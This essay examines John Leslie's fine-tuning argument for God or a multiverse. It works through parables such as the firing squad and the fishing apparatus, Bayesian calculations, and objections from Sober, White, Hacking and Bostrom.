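# John Leslie's "God or Multiverse" Argument: Fine-Tuning and Observation Selection Effects

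## Leslie's argument and the claim that fine-tuning needs explaining

Many physicists hold that life could not have arisen if certain basic features of the universe, such as the strengths of its forces, had been slightly different. Philosophers call this apparent fact fine-tuning, and they disagree about what follows from it. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, gave one of the best-known answers in *Universes* (1989). He argued that two explanations are worth taking seriously: either a creator made the universe suitable for life, or there are a great many universes with varied properties, and living beings can only find themselves in a suitable one. He took his label, "God or Multiverse", from the American writer Henry Adams.

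Leslie's book opens with three questions. Did God create a universe specially suited to life? Do vastly many universes exist, ours being one of the rare kind in which life occurs? Or is there nothing very surprising in a universe that contains life? If the answer to the last question is yes, we don't need God or many universes to explain why our universe contains life, so Leslie has to argue that the answer is no.

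Leslie uses "fine-tuning" to mean only that small changes in the universe's basic features would apparently have made life impossible, without implying a tuner. A multiverse, which he also calls a "World Ensemble" or "Multiple Worlds", is a large collection of actual universes with varied properties. The design hypothesis is the view that some agent or principle outside the universe made it suitable for life. This includes Leslie's own God, an abstract creative principle. An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain observers. If all but three of ninety-seven trillion universes excluded life, living beings would only ever see those three.

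The last term is likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. Evidence favours whichever hypothesis has the higher likelihood, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The odds on a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio. In one of Leslie's examples, Smith deals himself thirteen spades at bridge and wins a million dollars. A fair deal produces that hand about once in 635 billion deals. Suppose you thought there was one chance in a thousand that Smith was a cheat, and that a cheat would risk so blatant a hand only one time in a million. The likelihood ratio is then about 635,000 to 1, and the odds that Smith cheated are roughly 635 to 1. So a hypothesis can start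 out improbable, make the evidence fairly improbable too, and still end up much more probable than its rival.

### The physics in 1989 and now

Leslie collected dozens of examples of fine-tuning from the physics of his day. He expected some to be mistaken and relied on their number, which he described as "clues heaped upon clues". Three of them have held up very differently since.

Stars make carbon by fusing three helium nuclei. The process runs at a useful rate only because the carbon nucleus has an excited state, the Hoyle state, with an energy very close to that of the ingredients, and the rate depends exponentially on the gap. Leslie wrote that the strong nuclear force, which holds nuclei together, had to be within perhaps 1 per cent of its actual strength for stars to make carbon in quantity. Similarly, in stellar models that Uzan reviews in *Fundamental constants* (2024), the output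 of carbon or oxygen falls by a factor of 30 to 1,000 outside a window of 0.5 per cent for the strong force and 4 per cent for electromagnetism. Newer calculations vary the masses of the light quarks instead of the force itself. Meißner, Metsch and Meyer (2025), in *Fine-tunings in nucleosynthesis and the emergence of life*, put the tolerance for those masses between 0.4 and 5 per cent, and for electromagnetism at 7.5 per cent. Leslie's 1 per cent is therefore still a reasonable figure, though it is towards the strict end of an uncertain range.

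His other claim about the strong force has failed. Two protons do not stick together in our universe. Leslie thought that strengthening the force by maybe 2 per cent could bind them into a "diproton", making stars burn some billion billion times faster, and that weakening it by about 5 per cent would break up the deuteron (a proton joined to a neutron) and make stellar burning impossible. Barnes (2015), in *Binding the Diproton in Stars*, puts the thresholds at 6 per cent up and 4 per cent down; other estimates for the diproton run to 13 or 15 per cent. But crossing either threshold would do less harm than Leslie thought. Barnes modelled a star made of equal numbers of protons and deuterons, which burns without the slow step that holds back the Sun. Its core settles at a different density and temperature, giving the star a familiar brightness and lifetime. The Big Bang would not have burned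 all the hydrogen to helium, as people used to argue, unless the force were about 50 per cent stronger. On the weak side, Fred Adams's review *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* (2019) reports that stars could support life even if the deuteron were unstable. Leslie's error should slightly lower confidence in the rest of his list, since it came from changing one number without working through how a star would respond.

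The cosmological constant, which measures the tendency of empty space to expand, is by contrast a better example now than when Leslie used it. He reported it as zero to one part in $10^{120}$, and marvelled that its components cancelled so well. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which most physicists attribute to a constant that is tiny but not zero. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, gives its size as about $10^{-120}$ of the Planck density, the natural unit when gravity and quantum mechanics combine. The physicist Steven Weinberg had calculated in 1987 that galaxies could not form if it were much above $10^{-118}$. The actual value is therefore not far below the limit for life but vastly below the natural scale, and physicists have no agreed explanation. Some symmetry in the laws might have explained an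 exact zero, but a value that is almost zero is harder to explain.

### The Fishing Story

Leslie argues mostly by parable. In the Fishing Story, you catch a fish in a cloudy lake and find that it is 23.2576 inches long. That seems to need no explaining, since every fish must have some length. Then you discover that your apparatus could only have accepted a fish of that length, give or take one part in a million. You might now explain the catch in two ways. The lake may hold millions of fish of different lengths, one of which eventually fitted, or somebody who wanted you to have a fish supper may have made one to fit. Leslie thinks you should immediately reject the idea that the lake held a single fish which happened to be the right length.

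If fish lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 50 inches, a lone fish has about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting the apparatus. With five million fish in the lake, the chance that at least one fits is about 99 per cent. A fit is also nearly certain if a competent well-wisher is responsible. Catching the fish therefore favours either of these explanations over a lone lucky fish by about a million to one.

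Leslie concludes more generally that a fact alone does not show whether it needs explaining. He says that a chief reason for refusing to attribute something to chance, and perhaps the only one, is that we can glimpse a tidy explanation for it. In an example he borrows from the storyteller Ernest Bramah, a silk merchant keeps his thumb over a small hole in a robe. The thumb has to be somewhere, but the merchant's wish to sell the robe obviously explains this position, and most other positions have no such explanation.

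A fact can also be evidence for two tidy explanations at once. Bob finds his treasure chest empty on an island where the only other people are Mike and Jim. This is equally good evidence against each of them, and they may have acted together. Suppose that before opening the chest, Bob assigned a probability of 4 per cent to theft by Mike alone, 4 per cent to theft by Jim alone, 2 per cent to theft by both and 90 per cent to no theft. Suppose also that if there was no theft, there was a 1 per cent chance that the chest would be empty for some innocent reason. After Bob finds it empty, the probability that Mike is guilty rises from 6 to 55 per cent, as does the probability that Jim is guilty. The probability that both are guilty is 18 per cent.

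"God or Multiverse" should be read the same way. God might have created many universes, just as the well-wisher might have stocked the lake with fish of every length. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), that the explanations still compete in a weaker sense, because if you knew that one was correct, you would have less reason to accept the other. If Bob learns that Mike was involved, the probability that Jim was also involved drops from 55 to 33 per cent.

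### Four reasons to think there is nothing to explain

One objection, made by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, is that something has to happen, and any outcome would be improbable and look amazing afterwards. Leslie answers with a poker hand. Your opponent holds an eight, six, five, four and three, which looks worthless, and any particular five cards have a 1 in 2,598,960 chance of turning up in a fair deal. Then you remember that under the rules you agreed on, this hand is a "Little Tiger" and beats yours, with a million dollars at stake. Remembering this doesn't change the hand's probability under fair dealing, but it raises its probability under cheating, and comparing the two should make you suspicious.

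Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, defends a modern version of this view. He argues that fine-tuning is far more probable if something other than chance was responsible, and concludes that we should endorse a non-chance explanation. That conclusion is too strong, because Bayes' rule also requires prior odds. Someone who starts out finding both God and the multiverse wildly implausible, and expects no help from future physics, can accept the evidence and still believe fine-tuning is a coincidence. Fine-tuning is evidence against brute chance, but how probable chance remains depends on how plausible the alternatives were beforehand.

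Another objection is that we can inspect only one universe. The philosopher D. H. Mellor argued that the world could only have been made once, so talk of its probability makes no sense. Leslie replies with a story in which Jones paints a bad landscape and tries to send it to Smith by thought alone. Smith then paints the same picture, down to every tree and cloud, and a philosopher objects that nobody can conclude anything from a single trial. The objection is silly, because one painting contains thousands of matching blobs of paint. Leslie also points to theories in which the forces took their strengths at random as the early universe cooled. A process like that has probabilities even if it happens only once. These replies show that a single case can be evidence, but they don't supply the probabilities, and we know very little about how constants vary compared with how paintings do.

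Perhaps the constants could not have varied at all. Landsman is inclined to think so in *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015), because rigorous versions of particle physics are so hard to construct that mathematical consistency may fix the values. Leslie responds to this kind of claim by asking us to imagine finding the words MADE BY GOD in the crystal patterns of granite all over the world, and a philosopher who explains that only laws producing those words are "really possible". He calls this explanation "ingeniously idiotic". His reply works against a bare appeal to necessity. If you know only that the constants had to take some value or other, you have no reason to expect a value that suits life, so such a value is still improbable. The reply works much less well against a theory from which physicists could calculate the constants. Leslie allows that there may be such a theory, and says that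 God might have selected it, or that different theories might hold in different universes. But then he needs a probability for whole theories, which is harder to establish than a probability for numbers.

The remaining worry is that life of other kinds might flourish under physics quite unlike ours, and we cannot survey every possible universe. Leslie compares our universe to a fly on a wall, surrounded by a large empty area, that is hit by a bullet. You may reasonably suspect a marksman, or a great many bullets, even if distant parts of the wall are thick with flies. All that matters is that there are no other flies nearby, where "nearby" universes are those with laws like ours but different constants. Some of these universes might seem to allow exotic life, in frozen hydrogen or on neutron stars. Leslie replies that such places lack the intricate chemistry of the only life we know, and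 that a universe which collapsed after ten seconds would contain no frozen hydrogen either. This is a good answer as long as the nearby universes really are lifeless, but the diproton research found habitable ones in a range that Leslie had thought contained none.

### Can the constants have probabilities?

All these replies assume that a life-permitting universe would be improbable by chance. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, deny that this assumption is justified.

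Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, explains the difficulty with an invented constant $K$. Its value is 12.4, and life requires it to lie between 8.0 and 20.2. If $K$ could have been any positive number up to a million, with no value favoured, the probability of a life-permitting value is 12.2 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.0000122. But if $K$ could have been any positive number at all, the probability cannot be spread evenly. If the range is divided into intervals of length one, an even spread must give each interval the same probability $p$, and these probabilities must add up to 1. Their sum is zero if $p$ is zero and infinite if $p$ is any larger.

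You could try to avoid this problem by letting the upper limit grow indefinitely. The probability of the life-permitting window then shrinks towards zero, which seems to support Leslie's argument. But the probability of every other finite window also shrinks towards zero, including one from 0.0000000001 to 10,000,000,000. Nobody would be impressed to learn that $K$ had to fall in that range, yet this method makes such "coarse-tuning" exactly as improbable as fine-tuning.

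Leslie's fly-on-the-wall analogy limits the comparison to nearby values, but it doesn't settle the probability because he has no rule for how near they must be. With Pruss's window, the probability is 49 per cent if $K$ ranges up to 24.8, about 1.2 per cent if it ranges up to 1,000, and about 0.001 per cent if it ranges up to a million.

Defenders have answered in two ways. One is to find limits in the physics. Barnes, in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* (2017), observes that a theory often stops making mathematical sense beyond a certain value of a constant, which gives a finite range. He adds that if physicists could never justify a proper probability distribution over their constants, they could not use Bayesian methods to test any theory that contains them, which would be a more serious problem than fine-tuning. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest, in *Problems with the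 Argument from Fine Tuning* (2005), had already objected that a finite range is not enough, because you also need an independent argument for the shape of the distribution. Hossenfelder illustrates the point in *Screams for Explanation* (2018). Physicists tend to assume a spread about one unit wide and then find very small numbers improbable. If they had assumed a spread of $10^{-14}$, numbers of that size would look typical.

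Pruss instead accepts the coarse-tuning argument. He imagines a bomb that will go off at some unknown place in an infinite universe. Nobody should worry that it will be near Earth, and it would be rational to bet against that at any finite odds, although standard probability theory cannot represent belief spread evenly over an infinite space. He concludes that the reasoning is fine and the theory is too narrow. His position is consistent, but if every finite window is equally impressive, it no longer matters whether the strong force has a tolerance of 1 per cent or 50, and the physics that started the discussion becomes irrelevant.

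The first route seems better, though it helps some examples more than others. The cosmological constant can be compared with a natural scale, although Hossenfelder's question about the shape of the distribution still applies. The strong force has no agreed range, and a tolerance of "1 per cent" is not a probability of 1 per cent. The 2021 paper *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* accepts the objection as legitimate and describes the problem as still open.

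### The appeal to surprise

Bostrom objects to the tidy-explanation principle itself. He grants that physicists have an ordinary reason to look for something deeper than a theory with twenty or so free constants, because simpler theories are better. That reason would apply equally if life did not depend on the constants. Leslie and others say that the connection with life gives a further reason to seek an explanation, because a life-permitting universe is surprising in a way that a dull one would not be.

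Bostrom tests this against an account of surprise by the philosopher Paul Horwich. Let $C$ be the beliefs that made an event $E$ seem improbable (here, that the constants fell out by chance) and let $K$ be some alternative. Then $E$ is surprising if:

- $P(E)\approx 0$;
- $P(C\mid E)\ll P(C)$, so that learning $E$ badly damages the original beliefs;
- $P(E\mid K)\approx 1$;
- $P(K)$ is small, but not too small.

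This is close to Leslie's principle, with $K$ as the tidy explanation. It does not capture everything we call surprising. In George Schlesinger's counterexample, a tornado touches down in three places and destroys three houses, which turn out to be the only buildings one man owned. This is very surprising, but no tidy explanation is apparent. Bostrom sets the objection aside because surprise is a matter of psychology, and asks whether Horwich's conditions might at least be sufficient.

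He then considers a universe that contains only one particular pattern of radiation. That exact universe is also very improbable by chance. If the multiverse made it probable, and if finding it would weaken the chance hypothesis, it would count as equally surprising. To avoid this result, Leslie's side has to show that the multiverse makes our observations probable but does not make the radiation probable. They cannot justify this difference by saying that our universe is the surprising one, because that is what they set out to prove. If they have some other argument for the difference, they can put the probabilities straight into Bayes' rule without mentioning surprise.

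Bostrom is right about this, but his objection weakens Leslie's argument less than it seems to. Leslie himself ties his principle to Bayes' rule, and the principle is still useful as advice on where to look for likelihoods, though it is no longer a separate piece of evidence. He then needs to explain why each hypothesis, God or a multiverse, should favour a universe with life over a universe of radiation. His reasons are that a benevolent creator would prefer a universe with living beings, and that, in a multiverse, nobody would be in a universe of radiation to observe it.

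## The firing squad and the case for a designer

Some people argue that we don't need to explain why our universe permits life, because if it didn't, we wouldn't be here to ask. Leslie answers with his best-known parable. You face a firing squad of fifty sharpshooters, who all fire and all miss. You could tell yourself that if they hadn't all missed, you wouldn't be considering the matter. That is true, but Leslie says it is not an adequate response. He thinks you should conclude that the sharpshooters wanted you to live, unless perhaps a huge number of firing squads are at work and you are one of the rare survivors.

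He concludes that an observation selection effect explains nothing unless there are several actual things to select from. In a companion story, Mr Richard learns that a monkey has typed a perfect sonnet on its only turn at a typewriter, and that a gunman would have shot Mr Richard at the monkey's first mistake. Because of the gunman, Mr Richard could only have lived to read a perfect sonnet. But this did not make the monkey any more likely to type one, so he should still suspect a trick. Similarly, if there is only one universe, our need for a universe suitable for life did not make it any more likely to be suitable.

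To put numbers on the parable, suppose that each marksman misses by chance one time in ten, independently of the others. The probability of fifty misses is then $10^{-50}$. Suppose also that you began by giving a plot to spare you only one chance in a million, and that a plot would make all fifty miss. By Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{plot}\mid\text{misses})}{P(\text{chance}\mid\text{misses})}\approx\frac{1}{10^{-50}}\times 10^{-6}=10^{44}$$

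The odds are then $10^{44}$ to 1 in favour of a plot. This result depends on how well the men shoot. If they were recruits who missed nine times in ten, the probability of fifty misses would be about 0.5 per cent, and the odds would be roughly 5,000 to 1 against a plot. The result also depends on the shots being independent. If the whole squad had faulty ammunition, they would all have missed without intending to spare the survivor. The survivor can therefore confidently reject fifty independent lucky misses, but needs to know more before concluding that there was a plot.

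### Sober's objection

The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that our existence stops fine-tuning from being evidence for design. Leslie's moral about explanation does not answer this objection, because Sober does not claim that our existence explains fine-tuning.

The objection starts from a fishing example by the physicist Arthur Eddington. You catch a large fish and take this as evidence that the lake contains mostly large fish. Then you notice that the holes in your net are too big to hold small ones. You would have caught a large fish whatever the lake was like, so the catch is no evidence about the other fish. Ignoring the net would break the rule that you should reason from all your evidence. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, illustrates the rule with a snake slithering towards you, which is alarming until you take into account that it is a harmless corn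 snake.

Sober treats our existence like the net. Let $E$ be the fact that the constants permit life, and $I$ the fact that we are here to make observations. Once you take $I$ as given, $E$ is certain under either hypothesis:

$$P(E\mid \text{design}\wedge I)=P(E\mid \text{chance}\wedge I)=1$$

The likelihood ratio is 1, so fine-tuning favours neither hypothesis, however small the life-permitting range is and however much a designer would want life to exist. If the objection works, it defeats the design argument without any dispute about physics or theology.

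But the same reasoning seems to apply to the prisoner. If he observes anything at all, he will observe that he survived, whether the squad meant to spare him or not. Sober at first accepted that the prisoner's evidence is also subject to a selection effect, which implies that a spectator could infer a plot from the misses but the prisoner could not, even though both observed the same event. Palonen (2009), in *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning*, makes this result look even stranger. A blindfolded prisoner knows that he has survived one of two squads, one with two marksmen and the other with a thousand. If he takes his survival as given, he has to think the squads equally likely, even though, with marksmen who miss one time in ten, the smaller squad was $10^{998}$ times more likely to leave him alive.

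### Where the objection goes wrong

Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, argues that Sober is wrong about what belongs in the background knowledge. The prisoner knows in advance that if he observes the outcome, he will observe that he survived, but he does not know that he will observe the outcome. The conditional is true whether or not there is a plot, and knowing it leaves the chance of fifty accidental misses at $10^{-50}$.

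Kotzen thinks that philosophers should stop trying to sort the background from the evidence. That you caught a large fish is also a fact about how you made your observation, and if you took that as given, no catch could be evidence for anything. He proposes counting all of this information as evidence and asking how probable each hypothesis $H$ makes the whole package:

$$P(E\wedge I\mid H)=P(E\mid H\wedge I)\times P(I\mid H)$$

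In Eddington's case, the size of the holes does not depend on the fish in the lake, so $P(I\mid H)$ is the same for both hypotheses and cancels out. The large fish is still no evidence. In the prisoner's case, the first factor is 1 for both hypotheses, but the second is 1 for the plot and $10^{-50}$ for chance, so his survival is excellent evidence of a plot. Kotzen also changes the fishing story so that an assistant who knows the lake hands you the coarse net only if most of the fish are large. Receiving that net is then evidence that most of the fish are large, although the net still guarantees that any fish you catch will be large.

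I find no good reason to treat our existence like the ordinary net.

Our existence resembles the assistant's net. A designer who wanted life would be more likely than chance to produce observers, and anyone who takes the observers as given ignores that difference. Fumagalli also rejects the objection from observation bias, but he adds that rejecting it does not establish any particular alternative to chance.

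### Evidence we already had

There is a related puzzle about evidence that everybody knows already. If you are certain of $E$, then $P(E)=1$ and $P(E\mid H)=1$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}=P(H)$$

and $E$ cannot change your opinion of anything. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980. It can't be right as it stands, because astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and it still counted in favour of general relativity.

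The usual remedy is to ask how probable the hypothesis made the evidence before the event. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, applies this to your own conception. Suppose a couple has an 85 per cent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 per cent chance with it, and you initially think it equally likely that your parents did or didn't use it. Your existence then makes it about 99 per cent probable that they didn't. You were bound to find that you exist, but you have still learned something about your parents. Whitmire extends the reasoning to the origin of life on Earth, where it is less secure because there are many planets and observers can find themselves only on those where life began.

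"Before the event" is harder to define for the universe. There may have been no earlier time, and a person who did not yet know that life exists would have to be unaware of their own existence. Kotzen avoids this problem by using the objective probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence, regardless of what anyone knows. He acknowledges that Bradley Monton, who wrote about God and old evidence in 2006, doubts that the problem can be avoided so easily. Kotzen's solution is good enough if the chance hypothesis gives the constants a probability, but McGrew and her colleagues dispute that assumption.

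### Does it matter that the prisoner was already alive?

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), Sober identifies another difference between the prisoner's case and ours. The prisoner can take it as given that he was alive before the shots, and his surviving them can still have different probabilities under chance and under a plot. We have no such starting point, because at any time when we existed, the constants already permitted life. Since the constants don't change, chance and design both make it certain that they permit life now. Sober allows that design might have an advantage over a version of chance in which the constants could switch from moment to moment between values that permit life and values that don't.

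The straw lottery, which Peter van Inwagen describes in his textbook *Metaphysics* (1993), has the same problem as the firing squad. You must draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576, and unless you draw the shortest, someone will kill you before you can notice that you failed. You find yourself alive and holding the shortest straw. Van Inwagen thinks you should conclude that somebody rigged the draw. But you were alive before you drew, just as the prisoner was alive before the shots. Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson also objected in 1998 that we know people can rig lotteries and why they might want to, but we have no such background knowledge about universes.

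Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* describes a thought experiment in which nobody exists before a coin is tossed. In an otherwise empty world, a machine called the incubator tosses the coin and creates people in closed rooms, in numbers that depend on how it lands. A version comparable to the straw lottery gives the machine two equally likely settings. On one, it always creates a single person. On the other, it tosses twenty coins and creates a person only if they all land heads, which has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. If you wake in a room and read a description of the machine, the first setting is about a million times more probable than the second. You can reach this answer just by discarding the possibilities in which nobody exists.

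Other cases support the same conclusion. Kotzen imagines you learning that doctors either carefully stored the fertilised egg from which you grew or threw it around the laboratory. Your existence is evidence that they stored it carefully, even though you had no earlier life as an observer. In Leslie's version, a mad scientist fishes for ten seconds with the apparatus from the Fishing Story and destroys a frozen ovum if she fails. A boy who grows from the ovum should refuse to believe her if she says that she set aside only one ovum and fished only once.

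Sober could consistently insist that all these people should draw no conclusion, but this has an awkward consequence. Everyone agrees that our existence refutes the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago. On Sober's method, our existence refutes a hypothesis that gave us no chance of existing, but does not count at all against one that gave us a chance of $10^{-50}$. The prisoner existed before the shooting, which makes the story easier to imagine but does not seem to affect the logic. Carlson and Olsson's point about background knowledge is more serious, because the incubator case comes with a description that we lack for the universe.

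### What a designer has to add

Design is more probable than chance only if a designer has a reasonable prior probability and there is some reason to expect that a designer would choose life. Suppose, for illustration, that chance would produce life-permitting constants one time in ten billion. Anne gives a designer a prior probability of one in a million, and thinks a designer would choose a universe with life one time in a hundred. Her likelihood ratio is $10^8$, which gives odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of design. Ben agrees with her about the physics and the prior, but thinks a designer would choose life only one time in a million. His likelihood ratio is $10^4$, which gives odds of about 100 to 1 against design.

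Kotzen is right that life supports design as long as design makes life more probable than chance does, even if life is still improbable given design. Ben's confidence in a designer has risen ten-thousandfold, though he still thinks chance is far more probable.

Defining the designer as one who wants life does not help Anne either. The likelihood rises to 1, but the prior falls to one in a hundred million, because she thinks only one in a hundred possible designers would want life. The odds therefore stay at 100 to 1. With firing squads, we have some independent knowledge of what marksmen want and how often people bribe them. Sober has long made a similar complaint about design arguments in biology, where we have no independent knowledge of the designer's goals.

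A physical mechanism can also be a rival to design. Hincks (2024), in *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?*, gives the example of the density of the early universe. If it had been 1 per cent higher one second after the Big Bang, the universe would have collapsed in less than seven minutes. Most cosmologists explain this apparent precision by inflation, a very brief burst of enormous expansion that would have brought the density close to the required value from many different starting points. Inflation is like faulty ammunition in the firing squad story, a single cause of many apparently lucky results. Leslie knew about inflation in 1989 and replied that it seemed to need fine-tuning of its own. He may be right, but the example should make us cautious about multiplying the improbabilities of separate constants.

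### Leslie's God and Swinburne's

Leslie follows the Neoplatonists, ancient philosophers who traced everything to an abstract first principle, and thinks of God as a principle rather than a person. He suggests that the world exists because it is ethically required, and that this requirement is itself creative, without anyone having to act on it. He also mentions the philosopher A. C. Ewing's idea that a divine person exists because it is good that such a person should.

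Such a principle would favour life, just as a benevolent creator would. Leslie appeals to simplicity to support the prior probability. An unlimited power to create what is good seems simpler to him than one that could create a world containing sixty million and thirty-one cabbages but no more.

Van Inwagen admired Leslie's book but did not accept its account of God. In his review, *Leslie, UNIVERSES* (1993), he objects that an ethical requirement is an abstraction, and that abstractions don't do anything. The beauty of Gothic architecture, for example, never produced a cathedral without people who wanted one. Van Inwagen also denies that the existence of life is ethically required. He observes that, on Leslie's account, the requirement sets the laws and starting conditions of the cosmos but has no local effects, not even on what people believe about ethics. This restriction helps Leslie with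 the problem of evil, because he need not explain why God prevents some disasters and not others. But it is hard to see why goodness could produce a universe but never anything smaller. Leslie's principle would predict life quite well if it worked, so its main problem is its low prior probability.

Richard Swinburne, the best-known defender of a personal God in this debate, argues in *The Existence of God* (1979) for a being with unlimited power, knowledge and freedom. He too thinks that having no limits is simpler than having a particular limit, and that this simplicity gives God's existence a respectable prior probability. A perfectly good God would have reason to create embodied people who can learn about the world and choose between good and evil, and they need an orderly universe to do so. This explanation is easier to understand than Leslie's principle because we all know what it is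 for a person to want something and act on it.

The hypothesis of a personal God has other difficulties. J. L. Mackie objected in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) that every person we know of acts through a body, so a mind whose intentions take effect directly is not a simple extension of anything familiar. An all-powerful God could also keep people alive under any physics, and so would not need suitable constants. Swinburne can reply that God prefers life to arise from regular laws, but this further assumption makes his hypothesis less probable. Suffering is also evidence against a perfectly good creator, even if fine-tuning is evidence for one.

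Hincks, an astrophysicist who also works at the Vatican Observatory, raises a religious worry about this way of arguing. Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers have often held that it is much easier to say what God is not than what God is. Estimating the likelihood of life given God requires predicting what God would do, so a believer in this tradition may have less to put into Bayes' rule than Swinburne does.

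Leslie does not think that fine-tuning singles out God. He expects some ambiguity, because if the cosmos were too obviously made by God, its inhabitants might be puppets rather than free beings. The evidence remains unclear even if God had a good reason to leave it that way.

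## Whether fine-tuning is evidence for many universes

In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that it is a mistake to count fine-tuning as evidence for many varied universes on the grounds that they would explain why ours permits life. He called this mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy. A gambler enters a room just as somebody is about to roll two dice, sees a double six, and concludes that there have been quite a few rolls that evening. A hundred rolls do have about a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one double six. But the gambler saw one particular roll, which had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six however many others there were.

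Leslie, P. J. McGrath and another critic, Whitaker, independently replied in 1988 that the gambler could have walked in on any roll, but nobody could have observed a universe without life. Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, retells McGrath's example. Jane falls asleep while an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once, and somebody will wake her only if at least one of them gets a double six. Her chance of waking is 1 in 36 with one player and 94 per cent with a hundred, so her waking favours a hundred players over one by about 34 to 1.

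### This universe or some universe?

The philosopher Roger White gave a stronger version of Hacking's objection in *Fine-Tuning and Multiple Universes* (2000). Suppose that a universe can have any of $n$ equally probable settings and that only one of them permits life. If there are $m$ universes, and their settings are independent, then:

$$P(\text{some universe permits life})=1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^m$$

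$$P(\text{this universe permits life})=\tfrac{1}{n}$$

The probability that some universe permits life grows with the number of universes, but the probability that this one does stays the same. Since we know that this one does, White insists that we use that more specific evidence. Similarly, if his friend Adam got drunk last night, it's more likely that somebody in the room feels sick, but White can't conclude that Adam got drunk because White himself feels sick. Philosophers call his argument the this-universe objection.

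White thinks that McGrath's Jane is in a better position than we are, because any player's double six would have woken her. But if a different universe had permitted life, other beings would have existed instead of us. Jane's story would fit our case only if we had started as disembodied spirits, waiting for a suitable universe to live in. In White's own version, every sleeper has a partner, and Jane wakes only if her own partner rolls a double six, so she learns nothing from waking about how many other pairs there are.

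Leslie had already conceded the main premise in 1989, that other universes couldn't have affected ours. He had even considered the disembodied spirits. But he still thought the inference was sound. He argued that if you shoot an arrow at random into a forest and hit Mr Brown, you have persuasive evidence that the forest is full of people, although the others did nothing to raise Mr Brown's chance of being hit. Anyone you hit would have been somebody in particular. In the same way, a large enough collection of universes makes it almost certain that some living beings will call some universe "ours".

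The arrow story shows that other people can be relevant without having any influence, but not that they are relevant from every point of view. You would have noticed anyone you hit. Mr Brown, however, already knew that he was in the forest, and the arrow was equally likely to hit him whether or not anyone else was there, so he learns nothing from his wound about how many people are around him.

Leslie's example of the typing monkeys has the same weakness. Mr Thomas learns that there were a vast number of monkeys in different rooms, each paired with a different man, and that each man would be shot unless his own monkey typed a sonnet. Leslie thinks that we are like Mr Thomas, and that the number of monkeys makes his survival unmysterious. But Mr Thomas is in the same position as White's Jane, because he existed before the typing began and a sonnet in any other room would not have saved him.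 White seems right here that Mr Thomas's survival gives him no evidence of other rooms, and that he should still suspect a trick.

### The frozen ova

Leslie's story of the mad scientist works better, because the losers never exist. In the full version, she has millions of frozen ova and fishes once for each. A boy who grows from one of them has been extremely lucky, but Leslie thinks he can believe her account about as easily as a report that she had fished repeatedly for the same ovum until she succeeded.

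Goff reaches the opposite verdict about a similar case. Jane learns that the doctor who carried out her mother's IVF was having a nervous breakdown and rolled dice, intending to fertilise the egg only on a double six. The doctor never did this again. Jane concludes that many other doctors must have done the same with other eggs. Goff says that this is a bad inference, because their rolls did not affect whether her egg was fertilised. He agrees that she could reasonably infer repeated rolls for her own egg. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of report that Leslie treats as equally believable.

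Some of the difference comes from the details. An outbreak of dice-rolling among doctors is absurd. If Jane initially gave it a probability of one in a million, evidence that favoured it by 34 to 1 would raise that only to about one in 30,000. She could have evidence for it and still be right not to believe it. Leslie's boy, however, has the scientist's word that the other ova existed.

A cleaner test removes both distractions. A scientist tosses a coin to decide whether to prepare one ovum or a hundred. She rolls two dice once for each ovum, and lets it develop only if she gets a double six. You grow from one of these ova and learn about the procedure, but not how the coin landed. Should you think that she prepared a hundred?

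### Bostrom's angel

White accepts that "some universe permits life" is evidence for a multiverse, but denies that "this universe permits life" is. Bostrom objects that this has a strange consequence. If you already knew that some universe permits life, learning that it was this one would have to make a multiverse less probable, and learning that it was a different one would have to make a multiverse more probable. He sees no reason to treat our universe differently from the others.

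If you already knew that our universe existed, finding life in a different universe would prove that there were at least two. So Bostrom's argument works only if the existence of our universe is part of the evidence, rather than something we can take for granted.

He also offers a parable in which an angel knows that God has created either one universe or many, and thinks these equally likely. A messenger then reports that a particular universe, $\alpha$, exists. If the messenger had set out to look for $\alpha$, his report would favour many universes, because a larger creation was more likely to include it. But if he would have reported whichever universe he found, his report would favour neither hypothesis.

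Bostrom thinks we are more like an angel whose messenger looks for any universe that contains observers, since nobody observes the others. If God made sure there would be such a universe, the messenger's report still favours neither one universe nor many. But if each universe had only a small chance of containing observers, the report favours many universes.

Suppose that this chance is one in a thousand. A single universe then has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving the messenger something to report, and a thousand universes have a 63 per cent chance. His report therefore favours a thousand universes over one by about 632 to 1. But it barely distinguishes ten thousand universes from a million, because either number makes an inhabited universe almost certain. With a million, $\alpha$ is more likely to exist, but the messenger also has more inhabited universes to choose from and is less likely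 to choose $\alpha$, so the two effects cancel out. Bostrom therefore concludes that fine-tuning favours theories on which there is likely to be at least one universe with observers, but that a theory that meets this condition gains no further support from having more such universes.

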